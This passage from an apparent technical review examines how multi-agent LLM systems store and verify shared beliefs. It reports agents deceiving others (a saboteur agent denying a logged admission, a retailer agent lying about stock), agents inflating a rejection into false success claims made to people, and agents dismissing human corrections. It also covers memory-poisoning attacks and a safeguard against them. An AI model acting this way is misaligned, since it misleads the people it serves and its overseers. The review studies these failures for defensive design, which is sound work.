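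MAST also cannot show whether shared or private state is safer. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Cemri and colleagues drew their cases from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's failures (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) depend on that shared setup and have no counterpart in the newer taxonomy, which covers agents with separate contexts. The newer taxonomy includes failures that can arise only when agents have private information or work for different people. Neither taxonomy compares how often the same agents would fail under each design.

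### A village of agents with private memories

The AI Village is a long-running experiment by AI Digest, which tracks what AI agents can do. It started with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich describes its failures as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She selected revealing episodes rather than measuring the failures.

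Each agent has a private memory file and its own computer. The agents share a group chat and can exchange emails and documents. At the start of a session, the harness gives an agent its goal, its memory file and the recent chat. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to its memory, and when the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. The summary can keep a claim such as "I checked the document thoroughly" but lose the details of the check and any doubts about it. During a session, the agent can compare the claim with its action log, but in a later session it may simply accept the claim.

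The agents also write a great deal for one another, including handoff notes and onboarding guides, but they rarely return to these records. They sometimes write down a lesson and later relearn it, even though they can search the Village's history. Kozobarich cites a similar result from a simulation called TerraLingua, in which records made information more stable across agents and over time only when agents read, changed and reused them.

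In one game, the agents built a program together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to hide references to eggs in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it, even after another agent produced the timestamped log. Some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologized for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in an accurate shared record. A rule to settle such disputes by looking up the original message would have worked better than discussion.

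The game also shows how a correction can fail to reach an agent's memory. The agents voted out Claude Code after a technical fault affected its behaviour. An administrator confirmed the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand. One of them still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues", and nothing prevented it from doing so.

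### When the common reference is wrong

A group's shared reference can also become inaccurate while its members continue to agree, a failure known as shared-understanding drift. In the Village, several agents came to believe in a document that did not exist and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded a search and a discussion, which was evidence of what the agents had done but not that the document existed. A history of the Village later described the episode as the moment when the agents chose to trust their own collective experience.

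Another false belief grew as agents repeated it. For a project to reduce poverty, they built a website that helps people find which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that their tool was useful and saved that claim in memory for future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool for more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90%.

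Pooling the agents' memories would not have corrected either belief, because the mistake was already widespread. A shared model with provenance could have helped in the Heifer case by linking the claim to the original email, where any agent could have seen the rejection. It would have helped more if the harness had refused to save claims about a customer without a supporting message from that customer. Something would still have had to check that the message supported the claim. Kozobarich also mentions an experiment in which agents adopted false statements as memories after other agents presented persuasive but false evidence for them.

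Someone must also have the authority to correct the common record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents have:

- Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organizations agree on rules for a shared environment.
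- In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

The Village is close to the first tier. Its administrators corrected the record about Claude Code in a message that each agent was free to reinterpret, though they could have made the correction binding. In the second tier, no single organization can make a correction binding across the whole system, and the participants' interests can conflict.

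A retailer's agent might falsely tell a supplier's agent that it has plenty of stock, to get a lower price. The supplier's agent then has a false belief, but the retailer's agent may be doing what its owner wants. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes cases like this, where the same act is loyal to one party and a failure for another. A stock record that both companies can read would prevent the deception only if the retailer's agent could not write to it freely. The companies would have to agree on who may enter a stock figure, what evidence it needs and who may inspect the shelf.

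## What can be traced and verified under each design

A retailer and a supplier that share a stock record still have to agree on what counts as verifying it, because people use "verified" for at least four different checks.

| Check | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Does every entry have a recorded origin? | A log of who wrote it, when and from what evidence |
| Rules | Did every update obey the stated rules? | The rules, and the state before each update |
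| Contradiction | Can all the entries be true together? | Every entry that a rule connects |
| World | Do the entries match the facts? | A new observation |

Suppose an employee counts 10 units on Monday and attaches the count sheet to the entry. On Tuesday a sales agent reserves 7, and the method confirms that 7 is no more than 10. The record then shows 10 units, with 7 reserved and 3 free. It passes the source check because every entry has an author and a date, the rule check because the reservation stayed within the limit, and the contradiction check because the figures add up. But four of the boxes the employee counted were empty, so the shelf holds 6 units and the record fails the world check.

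The other checks can also fail separately. An agent that overwrites the 10 with a 3 breaks a rule but may still leave a complete record of what it did. If Leeds and Lyon each reserve 7 while the link between them is down, both follow their local rules, but their combined reservations of 14 exceed the total.

Only a new observation can complete the world check, whatever the design. For the other checks, it matters where the state is stored.

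| Design | Source | Rules | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private beliefs with messages | Engineers can search the logs if the harness kept each agent's full context | Only for actions that go through a checked tool | Someone first has to extract the beliefs from text |
| Private explicit records | Each record can list its sources | Each agent's harness checks its own updates | A program can compare records that use the same terms |
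| Shared log or blackboard | Every post can include its author and evidence | Posts go in unchecked unless designers add a filter | Readers may notice, but nothing blocks the post |
| Shared typed model | Each method call can log its caller and evidence | The method checks before the change takes effect | The platform blocks whatever the declared constraints forbid |
| Learned shared network | Nobody can link a number in the state to one observation | Designers can test only what the network outputs | Someone first has to decode the state |

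### Storing reasons with beliefs

An engineer can use a log to find where a false entry came from, but a program can't use it to determine what else to withdraw. Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, make this possible by storing each belief with the reasons for it. In Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), a reason can require some beliefs to be present and others to be absent. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise.

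Suppose the company's record contains these five entries, and then a second employee recounts the shelf and finds 6 units.

| Entry | Reasons | Before the recount | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday's count sheet shows 10 | Observation | In | In |
| 2. The shelf holds 10 | Entry 1, unless there is a newer count | In | Out |
| 3. An order of 7 can ship on Friday | Entry 2 | In | Out |
| 4. No need to reorder this week | Entry 2 and a forecast of 8 sales | In | Out |
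| 5. We need a van on Friday | Entry 3, or another customer's order for a different product | In | In |

The new count triggers the exception in entry 2, so "the shelf holds 10" goes out. Entries 3 and 4 go out too because they have no other support. Entry 5 loses one reason but keeps the other, so the van stays booked. Entry 1 is unaffected because the sheet still shows 10, even though the shelf doesn't hold 10.

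Doyle's system keeps withdrawn entries. If the second employee turns out to have counted the wrong shelf, someone withdraws the recount, and the system restores entries 2, 3 and 4 without deriving them again. The system also does not allow circular support. If two agents each believe there are 10 units only because the other reported it, it accepts neither belief. When entries contradict each other, the system traces them back to their assumptions and withdraws one of those assumptions.

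Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a system that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "The order can ship" would hold if Monday's count is right, and "we must reorder" would hold if the recount is right. The system marks the two assumptions as incompatible but keeps both conclusions available, much as Hearsay-II kept rival readings of a sentence. The number of possible sets doubles with each added assumption, so 20 assumptions allow about a million sets.

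The name "truth maintenance" is misleading because the system keeps beliefs consistent with their recorded reasons, whether or not those reasons are true. Some researchers prefer "reason maintenance". The system also cannot undo actions based on a belief it later withdraws, such as sending an email that promised delivery on Friday.

The recorded reasons are another weak point when the agents are language models. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, point out that truth maintenance assumes logical sources, while language models are statistical. An agent can record a reason that played no part in its conclusion or leave out one that did. PlanFence, which links a saved plan to the versions of its inputs, partly avoids this problem because software records the links.

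### Choosing between conflicting entries

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab built the Conflict Resolution Tracer, a program between the agents and their shared memory that uses no language model. Each new claim goes through four stages:

1. The program checks the claim's format and evidence, and adds fields that agents may not fill in themselves, such as an authority score.
2. It freezes an entry whose value keeps flipping back and forth, and locks the entry so that only one writer can change it at a time.
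3. If the claim conflicts with the existing entry, the program scores both.
4. It saves the result, archives the loser and links the new entry to its predecessors.

The score is Ψ = (R + C + T)/3. R is recency, which halves every 24 hours by default. C is the strength of the evidence, which is up to 0.90 for a database record, for example, and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim. T is the writer's track record in the entry's subject, starting at 0.5. The agent's own stated confidence does not affect the score. If the new entry's score differs from the existing entry's by less than 0.05, the program keeps the existing entry active and stores the new one as a pending alternative.

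These rules make every decision easy to explain, but an explainable decision can still be a bad one. Suppose a database record from three days ago gives 10 units, and an agent now claims 20 without evidence. If both writers have a trust score of 0.5, the scores are:

- Database record: (0.125 + 0.90 + 0.5)/3 = 0.51
- Agent's claim: (1 + 0.30 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60

The bare claim wins because it is newer. With a half-life of 30 days instead of 24 hours, the database record would score 0.78 and win. Whoever sets the half-life therefore decides many conflicts in advance.

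Jlassi and colleagues compared the program with a store that keeps whichever claim came last. The table covers a set of web questions and a synthetic memory test. A wrong overwrite means the correct value was among the claims but the program chose another.

| | Web questions, last write | Web questions, Tracer | Synthetic, last write | Synthetic, Tracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 89% | 21% | 97% | 58% |
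| Correct, of those decided | 38% | 42% | 59% | 69% |
| Correct, of all cases | 34% | 9% | 57% | 40% |
| Wrong overwrites, of those decided | 12% | 4% | 23% | 13% |

The Tracer made fewer wrong overwrites largely by leaving cases undecided. This is reasonable for a medical record but works poorly for an agent that must answer a customer immediately. The Tracer's higher accuracy on the cases it decided was statistically significant only in the synthetic test. On a third set, of social media rumours, it was right in 18% of the cases it decided, compared with 16% for the last write, a difference that chance could explain.

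Replaying the same claims one after another always produced the same final state. When agents submitted them at the same time, the final state matched in 30% of runs on one workload and never on the other two. No claim was lost, and an auditor could still see which claims had competed, but a rerun could leave a different one active.

### Tracing entries in a working service

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them develop. They wrote 50 chains, each made up of an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a verification, in that order. Starting from each chain's last entry, their software traced all 50 back to the observation and identified the correct writer at every step.

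The test program supplied the link from each entry to its parent. The result therefore shows that the service preserves links, which tracing requires, but not that agents would record the right ones. Some earlier runs lost parts of chains because the service accepts only 10 writes per second and rejected the rest, and a single missing entry is enough to break a chain.

The service also marks an entry as outdated when a newer one gives a different value for the same property of the same thing. This worked in all 90 test cases where both entries got into the store. But the service detected a contradiction in only 98 of the 200 cases, because a filter against near-duplicates had rejected 206 of the 400 writes before they reached the contradiction detector. "10 units free" and "6 units free" are nearly the same sentence, so such a filter is most likely to block the corrections that matter. Margalit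 and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first.

The service resolves contradictions by keeping the newer entry, so a mistaken recount would replace an earlier correct count. Because the study has no baseline, it doesn't show how much better the service is than an ordinary database with timestamps.

Its most useful result may be a failed check of the service's rule about which agents could read which groups' entries. The search function applied the rule only partly, and a direct request by entry number bypassed it entirely. The developers fixed the direct route within a day, and in a new test none of 36 forbidden requests got through. A stated rule gives little assurance that access is restricted until someone has tested every route to the data.

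### An explicit graph of beliefs

A group at the University of Liverpool proposes going further and recording each agent's beliefs as a graph. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each belief is a record with five parts, bᵢ = (vᵢ, uᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ, rᵢ):

- v is the strength of the belief;
- u is the uncertainty about it;
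- e is the trail of evidence;
- s is the reliability of the source;
- r is how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

A language model proposes changes to the graph, and a "cognitive firewall" accepts, limits, postpones or rejects them. The largest change it allows is B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r), where η is a scale factor, Q summarizes the quality of the evidence, and r here measures pressure in the current message, such as urgency or flattery. With η = 1, Q = 0.8, u = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, so the firewall would cut a proposed change of 0.6 to 0.2.

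Oddly, under this formula, the less certain an agent is, the less it may learn from new evidence. With perfect evidence and no pressure, an agent with an uncertainty of 0.9 may move by only 0.1, while one with an uncertainty of 0.1 may move by 0.9. When agents instead weight estimates by precision, the less certain agent moves further.

The prototype's best-known result comes from 1,013 requests that invited a model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to deceive. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, rated 67.9% of the model's direct answers unsafe. With the firewall, unsafe answers got through on 8.2% of requests. A simpler check, in which a language model assessed the proposed belief change without the graph, let through only 3.7%. The graph's advantage is that it blocked only 2.5% of harmless requests, while the simpler check blocked 25%. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the first on 82% of a comparison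 sample, but on only 55% of cases where a model might have been hiding its abilities.

In a separate test with 400 attacks through tools and memory, the graph and a plain list of trusted tools both stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate tool. The graph had an advantage when attacks developed over four rounds, for instance through several sources that traced back to one origin, or through many small changes from a trusted source.

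| Safeguard | Unsafe updates accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of verified sources | 24 |
| Classifier trained on information about sources | 20 |
| Graph without checks for common origins and accumulated change | 74 |
| Full graph | 0 |

The full graph blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. Li and colleagues designed the attacks to exercise two of its checks, tracing evidence to its origin and adding up changes over time, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. But without these checks, the graph did no better than having no safeguard. The benefit came from the checks, which a shared store could run without the rest of the belief graph.

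These tests used one model at a time, not a team. The published curves for manipulation and the party game Werewolf come from simulations. The researchers assumed how beliefs would change with and without the safeguard, so the curves illustrate the proposal but are not evidence for it.

### Local checks without a central state

Zaichyk (2026) argues in *Semantic Fusion* that verification does not need a central store. Each agent holds a slice of the common memory, containing only the kinds of entry that concern it. An agent checks each change against a common ontology before making it. Other agents receive the change only if it touches their slices, and they check it again before accepting it.

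Formally, agent a's local memory at time t satisfies Mₐ(t) ⊆ πₐ(M(t′)) for some t′ ≤ t. Here M is the combined memory of all the agents, πₐ selects the part in a's slice, and the earlier time t′ allows for delay. Nobody has to store M in one place. Zaichyk's main guarantees are:

- the combined memory always obeys the ontology;
- each agent's history matches its part of the combined history, apart from delays;
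- if updates stop, every slice eventually becomes current;
- if every agent finds a safety rule satisfied in its own slice, the whole system satisfies it.

The number of messages per update grows with the number of agents whose slices the update affects. This is an advantage over broadcasting every update, which takes more messages as the team grows.

The proofs assume that every relevant update eventually arrives, and that agents merge each update exactly once and in the order the updates took effect. A separate result allows for lost messages, provided later updates keep writing to the same entries. These conditions are hard to meet in a decentralized system, but engineers know how to approximate them.

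The main model makes a more troubling assumption, that once one agent has validated a change, every other agent's check of it succeeds. Suppose both sales agents' slices show 10 free units, and each validates a promise of 7. When each agent receives the other's promise, its check should fail, but the model assumes this never happens. A real system would have to reject a promise that another agent had already made.

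Zaichyk states the guarantee for any safety rule, as long as the slices together cover the whole ontology, but the proof requires every term in the rule to lie within one agent's slice. Suppose the company has 10 units, and the Leeds agent sees only Leeds reservations while the Lyon agent sees only Lyon's. The slices cover everything, but if each office reserves 7 units, neither agent finds anything wrong even though the company has promised 14. Heng's proof about shared budgets shows that separate checks can't prevent this unless each office has a quota.

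Zaichyk tested the design with 250 scripted agents on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The agents made 11,325 updates and accepted no invalid ones. But the scripts never proposed an invalid update, so Zaichyk tested rejection only by deliberately adding three bad proposals. The simulation also had no true map of survivors, so the world check had nothing to compare reports with. A survivor existed only because a search agent reported one, which happened at random in 30% of the zones it searched.

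Zaichyk also allows for unreliable validators. If three must agree, each accepts 2% of invalid updates, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept an invalid update is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If all three miss the same faults, the chance stays near 2%, about 2,500 times as high.

Local verification works well for rules that one agent can check using only the information it holds, such as "a delivery must have a date". Unless a limit that spans several agents is divided into quotas, one agent must be responsible for the total, which makes that agent a small central authority.

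### Finding the fault in a log

If agents keep their beliefs private, an engineer investigating a failure usually has to start with their messages to each other. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a program has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on it in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

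| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Even the best models found the decisive step in fewer than half of the long logs.

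Some logs lack the information needed to attribute a failure. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but omits much of what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures that also records each agent's instructions, inputs and tool results, and compared the same method with more and less information.

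| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, plus the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Recording inputs is therefore worth the storage, and a team with private beliefs can do it as easily as one with a shared model. In the stock example, if the log contains only "7 units promised", an engineer cannot tell whether the agent read an old figure or ignored a current one.

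But even with a full record, the method picked the wrong step two times out of three. This is partly because "the cause" is hard to define. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it pass, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered. Their human experts did not always agree either. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

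A typed model would make some of this tracing easier, because the log would contain each rejected call and the rule it broke. It would not help much with a bad plan that broke no rule. Kosmos, for example, links its statements to papers and code, but its interpretations were often wrong.

### What a proof about a model covers

A model checker is a program that can examine every possible course of events in a model and prove that none breaks a rule, or calculate how likely a violation is. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, proposes that agents learn world models in a form that a model checker can process. The checker would run during learning to determine whether the agent's behaviour meets its specification in the model and how closely the model matches the environment.

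The second result extends the proof from the model to the real world. Suppose a robot's model gives a 0.1% chance of a collision over a delivery of 100 steps, and the model's probability for any event in a single step is off by at most 0.01 percentage points. Over 100 steps, these errors can add up to at most 1 percentage point, so the true chance of a collision is at most 1.1%. If the model could be off by a full percentage point per step, the errors could add up to 100 points, and the proof would place no useful limit on the robot's true chance of a collision.

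That error limit has to hold wherever the robot goes. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it, so the robot could crash even though the proof is valid. Delgrange wants the checker to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data there. When the robot enters a new area, a language model could also write a small program describing it, which the checker would test and send back for correction. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

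The same reasoning applies to the stock record. Suppose the company knows that its record never overstates the stock on the shelf by more than k units. If the reservation method allows promises only up to the recorded figure minus k, every promise can be met. With 10 units on record and k = 4, the method allows 6 units to be promised and refuses a seventh, so the company can meet its promises even if the shelf holds only 6. But the company has to count shelves to find k. In the British grocery stores, the median overstatement was 4 units among records that overstated stock, so a margin of 4 would be too small for many of them. Khan's machine-checked proofs about concurrent reads and writes likewise cover the order of operations but not the accuracy of the values, which has to be established separately.

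### Beliefs written down and actions taken

One objection to keeping these records is that a language model may write down one belief and act on another. The entry "3 units free" is text that the model produced, and the model's next action doesn't have to follow from it.

Agents do act against information they can see. Heng's teams overspent even though they could see the live count, agents in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* followed old plans despite having the revised requirement, and some agents in CooperBench did not do what they had promised.

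In other experiments, however, models did rely on written facts. Agents with no other source nearly always repeated a false claim from shared memory, and Heng's model solved every task once a sentence named the current version. One plausible explanation is that models use a written fact reliably when the task asks for it, and less reliably when it competes with an existing plan or goal. None of these experiments compared each of an agent's own written beliefs with its later actions, so they don't show how often the two are inconsistent.

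Zheng and colleagues found a related gap, in which a model's answers left out information that was present inside it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to identify the decisive step in a failed run. On short logs, Qwen 7B identified the right step at most 14% of the time, while the probe identified it 48% of the time. But the probe learned from labelled failures, so it may have picked up general patterns that the model never used, such as where errors tend to occur in a log. Because the result concerns a small model's answers about a log, it is only indirect evidence about beliefs and actions.

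Engineers can test whether an entry caused a decision by changing the entry and rerunning the decision. If "3 units free" becomes "10 units free" and the agent still promises 7, the entry probably did not cause the promise. Khan reran decisions based on outdated values this way, and the results depended heavily on the agent's job. A harness has to save the agent's full context for a rerun, and it may need several runs because a model's choices can vary by chance.

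The objection is more serious for some designs than for others. Where agents keep private records, an inspector may have only their written beliefs to examine, and in CoBel-World, Bob recorded a belief that Alice had never expressed. The Liverpool graph has a similar weakness because a language model fills it in. The objection matters less for a typed model, because the reservation method refuses an excessive request regardless of what the agent has written down.
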